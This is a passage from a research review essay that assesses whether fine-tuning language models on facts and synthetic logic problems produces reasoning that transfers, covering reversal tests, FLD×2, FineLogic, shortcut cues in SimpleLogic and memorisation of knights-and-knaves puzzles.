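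*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and several of the same datasets. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma-3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights, still scored near 0% on reversals. This doesn't contradict the above-chance result for the hierarchy, because the reversal test required producing the missing name or term, while the hierarchy test only required choosing among four options.

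They then hid parts of each sentence and trained the model to restore them. Accuracy rose to 45.0% on the celebrities and 16.7% on the nonsense comparisons. BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, reached 86.4% and 60.2% with similar training. But when the researchers never hid the first name or term in a fact, so that neither model had to predict it from the rest, accuracy fell back to 0%.

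This suggests that the models were learning each direction separately. Measurements of their internal states also support this. The state for a fact was far from the state for its reverse, and Coda-Forno and colleagues found no simple transformation from one to the other, though they can't exclude a more complicated one. Masked training seems to make the model store the same fact a second time. This is useful for recall, but it is poor evidence that the model has learned to reason backwards.

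### Adding the model's own inferences to the training data

The DeepMind researchers proposed using in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. If a model can draw the right conclusions from documents in its prompt, it can write those conclusions down, and the trainer can fine-tune it on both the conclusions and the original documents.

They generated the extra text in two ways. First, they gave a language model one sentence at a time and asked for everything that followed from it. Their instructions included an example in which "trillips are taller than zax" leads to "zax are shorter than trillips". Second, they put all the training documents in the prompt, picked one, and asked the model what followed from it given the rest. The second method can produce conclusions that need facts from two documents, which the first can't.

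They also split the documents into separate sentences for training. With the added inferences, a document may state the same fact several times in different words, so a model that has just read one version can easily predict the next and learns little from the repetition. Splitting prevents this. It consistently improved results with the added inferences but sometimes made ordinary fine-tuning worse.

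On the hierarchy, fine-tuning with the added inferences beat ordinary fine-tuning for both sizes of Gemini and across the different kinds of question, even those that only reworded a training fact. In some tests it also beat in-context learning. The researchers think this may be partly because fine-tuning makes the nonsense words more familiar to the model.

However, once the model has written the reversals into the training data, questions that test them are in-distribution rather than out-of-distribution. The example about trillips and zax is an especially clear case, because it demonstrates exactly the inference that the 100 comparisons test. High scores after this repair show that models can produce useful training data for themselves, but not that fine-tuning has taught the model to reverse facts whose reversals are missing from the training data.

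Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate hierarchies, each with 350 categories and 7,140 documents, and added inferences for only one. The model did no better on the other hierarchy than it did after ordinary fine-tuning. The two hierarchies had the same depth and number of branches, so this wasn't a demanding form of transfer.

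One could add inferences for the second hierarchy too. This is reasonable if the goal is to teach a model a known set of documents, but each document adds more work. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, someone also has to guess in advance which questions people will ask.

### Recalling the facts before answering

In these fine-tuning experiments, the model usually had to answer immediately. Chaudhry and colleagues studied what happens when the model can first write out what it remembers. A fact it writes out becomes part of the text it is working from, so it can reason about that fact as it would about one in the prompt.

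Gemini 2.5 Flash could already write a chain of thought, but the researchers trained it further to search its memory. They first used supervised fine-tuning on a few sample solutions, which a stronger model wrote based on 10 questions. They then used reinforcement learning on another 974 questions about the first hierarchy. To keep the comparison fair, they also used reinforcement learning to train the baselines that didn't write out their reasoning.

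On syllogisms, the fine-tuned model that reasoned before answering did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did nearly as well on the second hierarchy, where it had learned the facts but had not been trained to reason about them. This seriously qualifies the view that learning from the prompt generalises further. For inferences that chain several facts together, much of the gap seems to come from making the fine-tuned model answer immediately.

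Pure reversals were still hard. Chaudhry and colleagues returned to the invented celebrities and held back 30 names for testing. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed even with 16 attempts at each question. With written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. Asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, for example, it listed the people it remembered and checked each one's description. This requires recall only from name to description, and it fails if the model never recalls the right name or misremembers the description. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked clearly better.

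The basic gap has therefore held up in newer models, but the evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Arslan Chaudhry is an author of the 2025 Gemini study and all three follow-ups. A Stanford team that included McClelland, another author of *Latent learning*, found a similar pattern when they gave people and language models the same new material. People generalised robustly, while fine-tuned models largely failed to. When the material was in the prompt instead, models matched the people who hadn't found an efficient way to organise it.

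The advantage of learning from the prompt is also of limited practical use when the facts don't fit in a prompt or nobody knows which ones to supply, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes. The model then has to rely on its weights. The most hopeful result for such cases is the second hierarchy, where practice in recalling and combining one set of facts helped with another. The model had learned a procedure through changes to its weights, and that procedure carried over to the other facts. Reinforcement learning was responsible for much of this, so the result can't be credited to supervised fine-tuning alone, but it is evidence against the idea that training the weights can teach a model only about the facts it trains on.

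## The view that fine-tuning on logic problems teaches reasoning that transfers

In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) argue in detail that fine-tuning can teach transferable reasoning. They suggest that language models reason poorly because human writing, which makes up most of the pretraining text, contains few good examples of reasoning and many fallacies. They therefore fine-tune models on problems that a computer program generates, each with a correct solution.

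### Why the problems should have arbitrary content

Modus ponens, one of the simplest rules of inference, lets us infer G from F and "if F, then G". It is valid whatever statements F and G stand for. People tend to see this after a few examples, but the examples don't strictly imply it. If all of them mention the Earth, they also fit a narrower rule that works only for statements about the Earth. Morishita and colleagues therefore fill F and G with arbitrary content, so that the narrower rules no longer fit the examples.

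They also want the training data to include problems whose facts are not enough to prove the conclusion, so that models learn when a conclusion doesn't follow. In their early experiments, models that had learned to infer H from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" often inferred H from F alone.

First-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "all" and "some", has infinitely many valid rules, too many to cover individually, but they can all be derived from a small set of axioms. Morishita and colleagues include these axioms in proofs of different lengths. They add common derived rules such as contraposition, because models struggle to build long proofs from axioms alone. They also express each logical form in many wordings, so that the model can't just learn to react to one phrase.

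This argument shows which wrong rules the data would exclude, but only tests on other problems can establish that a model will learn the right ones.

### How a program generates a logic problem

The resulting corpus is called FLD×2 (Formal Logic Deduction Diverse). To make a problem, the program picks a rule at random and represents it as a tree, with the conclusion at the root and the premises as leaves. It then attaches more rules, either below a leaf that matches the new rule's conclusion or above the root if the root matches one of the new rule's premises. In the second case, the new rule's conclusion becomes the root. When the tree is big enough, its leaves become the facts, its root becomes the hypothesis to prove, and everything between becomes the worked solution.

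Next, the program adds up to 20 distracting facts, some of which closely resemble the useful ones. For example, if the proof needs "if F, then H", a distractor might be "if F and G, then H". The program then selects an English template for each formula and fills it with words from a vocabulary of about 100,000. The answers are split equally among "proved", "disproved" and "unknown".

The results read strangely. In one problem of this family, which Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) print in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, the task is to decide whether a gingerroot is not catadromous (a word for fish that swim to the sea to breed). The relevant facts are:

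- A certain wormhole "shines chemoimmunology".
- If the wormhole does that and is catadromous, a certain introitus is not macerative.
- The introitus is macerative.
- If the wormhole is not catadromous, neither is the gingerroot.

If the wormhole were catadromous, the introitus would not be macerative, which contradicts the third fact. So the wormhole is not catadromous, and neither is the gingerroot. Two further facts about the gingerroot are not used in the proof.

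### Gains on other benchmarks

Morishita and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama-3.1 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, on 100,000 of these problems. They used an optimiser that penalises large departures from the pretrained weights. Without it, the models performed worse than before fine-tuning, probably because nonsensical statements in the problems displaced factual knowledge from pretraining.

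None of the 31 test benchmarks came from the synthetic training corpora. In most tests, the prompt contained five demonstrations both before and after fine-tuning, so the gains are in addition to any benefit from the demonstrations. The demonstrations also make it less likely than usual that the gains reflect only better answer formatting.

| Benchmarks | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
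|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Natural language inference | 65.4 | 70.7 | 73.7 | 76.1 |
| Mathematics | 39.6 | 43.2 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Coding | 35.4 | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Common sense, reading and science | 60.7 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 68.5 |

The logic group includes LogiQA, ReClor and AR-LSAT, which GLoRE also used. It also includes tests of abduction, where the model must guess a missing premise instead of drawing a conclusion. On one abduction test, the larger model's score rose from 84.0% to 95.7%, although its training contained only deduction. These results count against the view that gains from fine-tuning stay within the tested distribution.

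The choice of logic problems made a large difference to logic scores. Two older synthetic corpora, PARARULE-Plus and RuleTaker, use only two rules and at most 100 words. Training the 8B model on them raised its logic average to 43.7 and 46.8 respectively, compared with 52.2 for FLD×2. On the 70B model, however, PARARULE-Plus raised the coding average by 3.0 points while adding only 0.3 on logic. FLD×2 raised coding by 6.2, so perhaps half of that gain had little to do with better logic.

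Morishita and colleagues then trained the 8B model on versions of FLD×2 that each lacked one feature.

| Training data | Logic average |
|---|---|
| No logic training | 42.8 |
| Full FLD×2 | 52.2 |
| 100 words instead of 100,000 | 52.2 |
| One wording for each formula | 52.2 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.5 |
| Two rules instead of about 50 | 50.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 |

The logic scores don't support their conclusion that every feature is indispensable. The average over all benchmarks falls with each change, but much of that fall comes from the common sense, reading and science benchmarks, where all five reduced versions score between 59.3 and 59.5, below even the untrained model. It would be odd for five different changes to lower these scores by almost the same amount, so I suspect some other difference between the runs is responsible.

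Cutting the vocabulary to 100 words doesn't test familiar against arbitrary content either, since 100 words combined at random still make nonsense. More surprisingly, a corpus with only one-step proofs gave 8.7 of the 9.4 points, so most of the benefit may come from learning which single steps are valid rather than from practice at building long proofs.

### FineLogic: four ways of writing the solution

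Zhou and colleagues used their evaluation framework, FineLogic, to study how the style of the worked solutions affects transfer. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 9,500 problems of proof depth 0 to 15 from FLD, the predecessor of FLD×2. They added 3,200 three-step problems from ProntoQA, a simpler synthetic dataset.

One set of solutions was in plain English. A second set defined symbols, translated every fact into logic and then gave the proof. A "filtered" version of the second set kept only the facts needed for the proof, and a "direct" version used symbols without defining them.

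Only two of the four tests use new datasets. FOLIO has 203 hand-written problems in fairly natural English, and Multi-LogiEval has 390 problems of depth 4 or 5. The ProntoQA test differs from the training data only in length, with five steps instead of three. The FLD test is mostly in-distribution, though 200 of its 1,100 problems need 16 to 19 steps.

| Model | Method | FLD | ProntoQA | FOLIO | Multi-LogiEval |
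|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question only | 31.7 | 64.6 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| | Chain-of-thought cue | 29.3 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 44.6 |
| | Few-shot | 41.0 | 48.9 | 46.5 | 59.4 |
| | Fine-tuned, English | 67.5 | 99.6 | 57.1 | 71.3 |
| | Fine-tuned, full symbolic | 63.2 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 59.7 |
| | Fine-tuned, filtered symbolic | 66.7 | 91.0 | 54.7 | 50.8 |
| | Fine-tuned, direct symbolic | 52.8 | 98.8 | 48.3 | 53.9 |
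| Qwen-2.5-7B | Question only | 46.6 | 90.6 | 61.1 | 37.0 |
| | Chain-of-thought cue | 50.4 | 90.4 | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| | Few-shot | 53.2 | 91.1 | 68.5 | 61.3 |
| | Fine-tuned, English | 71.0 | 97.4 | 62.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 53.0 | 98.8 | 72.4 | 71.0 |
| | Few-shot | 58.3 | 99.0 | 74.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Question only | 77.2 | 100 | 75.9 | 81.8 |
| | Few-shot | 77.3 | 99.4 | 81.8 | 84.6 |

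Qwen's three symbolic versions scored between 57.7% and 61.0% on Multi-LogiEval, so English solutions transferred best to that dataset for both models. Zhou and colleagues also tried LogiPT, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model to imitate a logic solver. It gave Llama its best FOLIO score, 61.7%, but only 57.9% on Multi-LogiEval. More elaborate prompting methods had erratic effects. One, Logic-LM, which has the model translate the problem for a solver, lowered Qwen's Multi-LogiEval score to 27.1%.

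Part of Llama's rise from 40.5% to 71.3% on Multi-LogiEval probably comes from a change in answer format rather than transfer of reasoning. Every correct answer in this test is "true" or "false", so chance level is 50%, but the prompt template also allowed "unknown". Llama and Qwen both started below chance, and about 9.5 points of Llama's 30.8-point gain and 13 of Qwen's 27.3 only brought them up to it.

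The few-shot scores support the same conclusion. With a worked example in the prompt and no change to the weights, Llama scored 59.4% and Qwen scored 61.3%. Fine-tuning did clearly better than this for Llama, but only three points better for Qwen, which is within the sampling error for 390 problems.

On FOLIO, Llama's gain of 2.4 points amounts to five questions. The standard error of a score near 57% on 203 items is

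$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{203}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. Both versions of the model answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not by enough. If fine-tuning corrected 15 answers and spoiled 10, for example, the net gain of five would be only one standard deviation from zero. Qwen gained three questions from fine-tuning and 15 from the few-shot prompt. The FOLIO results therefore give no good evidence of transfer, though they can't exclude a gain of several points.

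The FLD scores need a similar correction, because always answering "proved" would score 45.5%, well above Llama's 31.7% before training. On the longest proofs, where the correct answer is always "proved" or "disproved", Llama scored 46.0% after training on English solutions and 62.5% after training on filtered symbolic ones. Qwen did better with the English solutions (52.5%) than with the symbolic ones (45.0%). Some of these figures must come from different runs, because the scores by proof length imply that the English-trained Llama scored at most 66.6% on the whole test, but its reported score is 67.5%.

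### Better steps, but more unnecessary ones

Zhou and colleagues also checked the written solutions. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each step was valid and made only one inference, and the researchers checked whether later steps used its conclusion. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which every step passed.

| Model and method | All valid | All used later | All single inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
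| Llama, few-shot | 4.5 | 17.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama, English | 40.9 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama, full symbolic | 35.0 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Llama, filtered symbolic | 21.8 | 16.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama, direct symbolic | 33.7 | 10.2 | 25.1 |
| Qwen, few-shot | 10.1 | 35.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen, English | 27.6 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| Qwen, full symbolic | 35.3 | 9.1 | 19.8 |
| Qwen, filtered symbolic | 16.7 | 11.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen, direct symbolic | 19.7 | 0.3 | 11.9 |
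| DeepSeek-R1, few-shot | 13.1 | 33.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 7.6 | 56.2 | 4.4 |

Fine-tuning made fully valid solutions much more common, as one would expect if the models had learned rules of inference. But DeepSeek-R1 scored only 13.1% on this measure, despite being the most accurate model on FLD. Scores probably depend on matching the tidy layout of the training solutions as well as on sound reasoning. Fine-tuned models also wrote more steps that didn't help reach the answer, so they seem to have improved at making valid inferences but not at choosing useful ones.

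The researchers looked for changes inside the models by training simple classifiers on their internal states, using FLD problems with 10 to 20 steps. Training on English solutions raised Llama's score for recognising which steps could come next from 32.0 to 51.5, but raised Qwen's only from 43.3 to 44.3. Direct symbolic training gave the best scores for recognising unnecessary facts, raising Llama's from 9.9 to 18.5 and Qwen's from 7.4 to 18.5, but these gains are uncertain because there were only 100 test problems.

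Fine-tuning hardly changed how early in a solution the classifier could identify the right answer. Zhou and colleagues infer that fine-tuning mainly improves the way models work through a problem in writing. They also claim that it produces genuine logical reasoning ability, though they acknowledge that shallow pattern matching may explain some of the success on shorter proofs. Given the FOLIO scores, the claim of genuine reasoning ability seems premature.

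### Symbols or sentences

An experiment in *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested that the content of logic problems can be too abstract. The paper introduced ContextHub, a benchmark built from 256 logical templates. In the abstract version of one problem, "vxkgr or caunc" implies "ybyz", "ybyz" is false, and the question is whether "caunc" is true. In the version with context, uplift or erosion produces steep mountains, an area has no steep mountains, and the question is whether erosion shaped it.

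They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-3.5, on either 1,280 abstract problems or 1,280 problems with context, written in ordinary sentences. Models trained on abstract problems did well on those but struggled with the ones in ordinary sentences, especially at higher difficulty. Training on problems with context improved performance on both kinds. Problems from a single subject area worked about as well as a mixture from 11 areas, so variety of subject didn't explain the improvement.

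At the hardest of the four levels, training on problems with context lost its advantage. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on problems with context did slightly worse on such problems than the same model trained on abstract ones. Hua and colleagues suspect that the wording of very complex problems hides their logical pattern. The training and test problems shared templates, so the experiment measures transfer to new content but not to new logical forms.

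This fits the FineLogic results, where English solutions transferred better than symbolic ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Logical Phase Transitions* that training a model only on logical formulas markedly lowered its accuracy. FLD×2 avoids this problem because its sentences are in English, even though their content is arbitrary.

### Recent tests across logic datasets

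*Logical Phase Transitions* also includes a direct test of transfer between logic datasets. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets separately, then tested it on all four and on a new dataset of their own. With a chain of thought, the average change ranged from −0.81 to +1.03 points.

These averages suggest that logic training barely transfers, but the training also produced little gain in-distribution, so there was little to transfer. Training on ProofWriter lowered the ProofWriter score by 1.16 points, and training on FOLIO lowered the FOLIO score by 2.45.

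A more elaborate method, which combined English with logical formulas and moved from easier to harder problems, did better. The model, trained on the researchers' own dataset, gained 7.3 points on that dataset and an average of 3.1 on the other four, although its FOLIO score fell by about one point. The researchers built their dataset by adding logical formulas to existing material, so the other tests may be less new to the model than they seem.

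Results from training on ProverQA, another synthetic dataset, are inconsistent. *LOGICPO* (2025) cites scores of 88.40% on ProntoQA, 65.67% on ProofWriter and 68.57% on FOLIO for Llama-3.1-8B after training on ProverQA, and describes them as clear improvements. But in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the same model's accuracy on ProverQA itself fell from 46.30% to 44.65% after fine-tuning on ProverQA.

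In the same study, training on ProverQA raised Qwen2.5-7B's FOLIO score from 49.67% to 58.17% and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 88.89% to 85.62%. The test had 51 problems, with three attempts at each, so Qwen3-8B's loss was five answers out of 153. On ProofWriter, Qwen3-8B gained 1.3 points from supervised fine-tuning and 14 from reinforcement learning that rewarded steps a solver could verify. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning on its synthetic logic tasks did not reproduce the wider gains from reinforcement learning.

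Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, examined 400 FLD×2 training problems with a stated depth of 5 and found that, on average, only about two steps were common to every proof. A program that builds a five-step proof guarantees that five steps are enough, but a shorter or different proof may also exist.

This may not explain why Morishita and colleagues lost so little by removing long proofs. Juran and colleagues compared training problems that force most of their steps with problems of the same stated depth that don't, and found no difference in how well a small Qwen3 model told true conclusions from false ones. They trained the model only to give the answer, so the result might not hold for training on worked solutions.

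The mix of problems mattered more. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights did better on unseen benchmarks after training on 3,000 examples of mixed depths and problem types than after training on 3,000 FLD×2-style examples. Training only on deep problems was harmful. A model trained this way answered "neutral" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had a definite answer.

The models also carried over an assumption that didn't hold outside the training problems. Some of the added problems listed every fact about a small imaginary world, so anything unlisted was false. Models trained on them began to treat unstated facts as false in FOLIO, where the right answer was that the premises didn't settle the matter. Juran and colleagues mostly fixed this by hiding some of the facts in the training problems. None of the mixtures they tried fixed another failure. When they removed a premise that a conclusion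 depended on, the models still tended to answer that the conclusion followed.

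## Whether high scores come from the logical rule or from statistical cues

If a model still accepts a conclusion after a necessary premise is removed, it isn't relying on the proof alone. It may be using a shortcut, a statistical cue that usually predicts the right answer in the training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed how much of a high score could come from shortcuts. They trained a model that got nearly every test problem right, but its accuracy fell almost to chance on longer problems of the same kind generated by a different program.

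### The same problems from two generators

The problems belong to SimpleLogic, a deliberately narrow family. Each one lists some facts about a person, such as "Alice is kind", and some rules, such as "If smart and cautious, sad". The task is to decide whether another adjective must also apply to that person. The adjectives come from a list of 150, and their meanings don't affect the answer. A problem has 5 to 30 adjectives, at most four times as many rules as adjectives, and a proof depth of 0 to 6.

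The researchers first showed that BERT, the model they used, could solve the problems if it had the right weights. They set its weights by hand so that each layer carried out one round of forward chaining, which means applying every rule whose conditions hold and adding the conclusions to the facts. This hand-built BERT solved every problem up to depth 10. The experiment then tested whether training would produce such weights.

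One program, called rule-priority, picks facts and rules at random and then computes which adjectives follow. The other, label-priority, first assigns true or false to each adjective at random and then picks facts and rules that fit. Both can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but in different proportions. Each generated 560,000 problems, with equal numbers at every depth. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

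| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Label-priority, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

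Training on both kinds of problem gave nearly perfect scores on both, but a small change to the second generator brought the failure back.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. That conclusion is fair for the model trained on label-priority problems, which fell to 53% on proofs of only two steps. The other model is harder to judge, because it still got 96.0% of the unfamiliar depth-3 problems right. It may have learned a partly correct method that fails on longer proofs.

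### How counting rules can replace reasoning

A tiny version of SimpleLogic shows where a shortcut can come from. Suppose Alice is kind and the question is whether she must be sad. The only other adjective is "brave", and every rule has the form "if X, then Y", so there are six possible rules. "Sad" follows if the problem includes either "if kind, then sad" or both "if kind, then brave" and "if brave, then sad". When a program picks the rules at random, the chance that "sad" follows depends on how many rules it picks.

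| Number of rules | Possible sets of rules | Sets from which "sad" follows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 100% |

If the five sizes are equally common, a model that answers "yes" whenever there are three or more rules gets 79% of these puzzles right without using the content of the rules. Always answering "yes" would get 62%.

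In deductive logic, an extra rule can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, so problems with more rules tend to have more "true" answers in almost any collection. The correlation is therefore not a mistake in the design of the puzzles. In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for about half of the problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. The number of facts is a similar cue. So is the average number of conditions in a rule, because a rule with three conditions is less likely to apply than a rule with one.

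To test whether BERT used the number of rules as a cue to the answer, the researchers discarded problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. The model trained on ordinary rule-priority data scored 95.5% on ordinary depth-6 problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones. They say only the cue can explain this drop. However, a model trained on balanced data also did slightly worse on the balanced problems (94.4%) than on the ordinary ones (97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably a little harder regardless of the cue.

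The better evidence is that balancing the training data improved accuracy on a different distribution, from 57.3% to 68.1% on depth-6 label-priority problems. Most of the shortfall remained, perhaps because the model still relied on other cues.

Removing several cues at once soon becomes impractical. Of the rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are true. The share rises to 97.5% among those whose average rule length is also in a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also have exactly 58 rules. A thousand problems like these would include only nine false ones, so balancing them means keeping nine true ones and discarding the other 982. The program therefore has to generate about 56 problems for each one it keeps. There are also countless other statistics to check.

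This shows that discarding problems can't remove every statistical cue from a logic dataset. A model trained on such data won't necessarily rely on the cues, because shortcuts are rarely right every time and the model can still lower its loss by learning the rule. BERT also had to give its answer immediately. A model that learns from worked solutions, like those in the FLD×2 corpus, has to predict each step, and the number of rules in a problem is little help in predicting the next one.

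### When "none of the others" is the right answer

The GLoRE results don't show whether fine-tuning on one exam helped with another by improving reasoning or by teaching the model to use a cue in the answer options. Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested for such cues by altering questions from the same exams. They shuffled the four options, replaced the correct option with "none of the other options is correct", or did both. These are some of the accuracies on ReClor, where chance is 25%.

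| Model | Original | Shuffled | Correct option replaced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.02 | 57.34 | 19.19 | 18.47 |
| GPT-4 | 87.35 | 84.05 | 14.54 | 13.12 |
| Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned on three exam datasets | 71.00 | 65.60 | 13.80 | 11.40 |
| AMR-LDA, fine-tuned on the same three | 97.00 | 97.00 | 29.00 | 29.00 |

Shuffling made little difference here, so the models hadn't simply memorised which letter was right. (AMR-LDA scores each option separately, so the order can't affect it.) On LogiQA 2.0, shuffling halved GPT-4's score, from 52.30% to 26.16%, but on the original LogiQA the score rose from 43.24% to 52.83%. Memorised answer positions are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-4 is more likely to have seen the older dataset in pretraining. The LogiQA figures may also contain copying errors, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each have exactly the same score on both versions after the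 combined change.

Replacing the correct option had a far larger effect. Most models fell below chance, so they were drawn to particular wrong options. Bao and colleagues infer that the models pick whichever option looks most like a correct answer, without checking that the others are wrong.

That may be so, but replacing the correct option with "none of the other options is correct" also changes the task. If a question asks which option would most strengthen an argument, one of the remaining options may still strengthen it slightly, so the new option isn't clearly right. A careful person might hesitate too, so the scores are hard to interpret without human results on the same altered questions.

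Bao and colleagues also added altered questions to the training data. When half of Alpaca-7B's LogiQA 2.0 training questions had both changes, its accuracy rose from 15.48% to 79.15% on questions with both changes and from 19.12% to 35.37% on ordinary questions. They conclude that varied formats make a model more robust if the training set has more than 10,000 examples.

The training seems to restore most of the loss, but it also introduces a shortcut. The sentence "none of the other options is correct" appears only where it is the right answer, so a model can get those questions right by always choosing it. Results on the original LogiQA suggest that something like this happened. With half of the training questions altered, accuracy on questions with both changes reached 65.59%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 11.05% to 4.30%. On ReClor, the same training lowered accuracy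 on the altered questions from 27.20% to 16.40%. A fairer test would also include "none of the other options is correct" as a wrong option.

Varying the training data can remove one cue and add another. This matters beyond one experiment because varied training data is the common remedy for this sort of failure, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026).

Adding logically equivalent restatements to the passage and options in the prompt had an even larger effect than fine-tuning, raising GPT-4's accuracy on the shuffled and replaced ReClor questions from 13.12% to 87.66%. The restatements may have helped GPT-4 reject the wrong options. They may also have revealed the right one, because it would have been the only option without a restatement if the program could restate ordinary options but not the "none of the others" sentence.

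### Memorised puzzles and better scores on new ones

A model can also score well by remembering particular problems. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In a simple case, Ann says, "Bob is a knave," and Bob says, "We are both knights." If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight and his claim would be true, but then Ann would be a knight too. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

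Now suppose Bob says, "At least one of us is a knave." This reverses the answer, although the puzzle looks much the same and takes the same kind of reasoning. A model that has memorised the first puzzle will probably get the second one wrong.

Xie and colleagues turn this idea into a memorisation score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles solved both before and after a small change}}{\text{all puzzles}}$$

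If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after the change, its score is 0.5. Two of the six kinds of change altered the logic, by replacing a whole statement or one part of it. The other four were unusual names for the people, other words for "knight" and "knave", reordered statements, and swapped roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of people. For eight-person puzzles, the memorisation score on the training set was about 0.5. This is good evidence of memorisation, although ordinary unreliability could explain some of it. A model that has memorised nothing and solves any puzzle of a given difficulty with probability p will solve a puzzle but fail its altered version with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

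Changes to the logic gave higher memorisation scores than most changes to the language. The exception was swapping the roles so that knights lie, which reduced accuracy nearly to zero and gave Llama a memorisation score of about 0.8. The researchers suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. If so, this is a different kind of failure, because a model could reason correctly from the usual definition and still get every answer wrong.

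The same fine-tuning also improved performance on puzzles that the models couldn't have memorised. Training on puzzles with a given number of people generally raised accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. GPT-4o-mini, trained on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. An answer counts only if it identifies all eight people correctly, so random guessing would succeed about once in 256 attempts. Neither guessing nor a better answer format can explain the 52%. With 10,000 training puzzles, accuracy on new four- and five-person puzzles was about 90%.

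This is real transfer, although all the test puzzles come from the same family. It also shows that a high memorisation score doesn't rule out learning, since a model may remember some training puzzles and solve others with a general method.

Two further experiments are less convincing. In one, the researchers trained Llama on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it still improved. They suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct in each answer. But they made each wrong answer by reversing the roles of a random number of people. If every number was equally likely, a five-person answer would have had only two of the five roles right on average, which is worse than guessing. Llama may have learned mainly to give a readable answer for every person. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve when all the answers in its five-person training set were wrong.

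In the other, a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly from the fine-tuned Llama's internal states. But the researchers tested it on the same 400 statements they had used to fit it, and it had thousands of inputs per statement, so a near-perfect score was easy to get. The classifier's much lower score on the model before fine-tuning is more informative.

In 2024, the best ordinary chat models solved 11% of eight-person versions of these puzzles without fine-tuning, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, solved 86%.

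### Chains of thought on strings of letters

Zhao and colleagues tested whether shortcuts matter less when a model writes out its steps. They used their letter-string tasks, which shift letters along the alphabet and rotate their order. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

In one test, the training data included three of the four possible pairs of operations and left out rotating twice. The models got 100% of familiar problems completely right but only 0.01% of those that required rotating twice, even though they had seen rotation as both a first and a second step. On these new problems, they always got the intermediate string right but then applied the wrong second operation, copying a pair from training.

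In another experiment, the models trained only on shifting and then rotating, and the test reversed the order. Every final answer was right, although every chain of thought was wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so a model could reach the right string by applying them in the order used in training.

Changing the length was just as damaging. Models trained on four-letter strings got every four-letter problem right but no three- or five-letter ones, because they added or dropped letters to make the answer four letters long. Models trained only on one-step problems couldn't do two-step ones.

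Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Some of their tests can't support this. A model trained from scratch only on shifting has no information about what the symbol for rotation means, so any learner would score zero. In the tests of format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced tokens at random, which could remove information that the answer depends on, such as a letter in the string or the name of an operation. The failure on new pairs of familiar operations is much better evidence for their conclusion.

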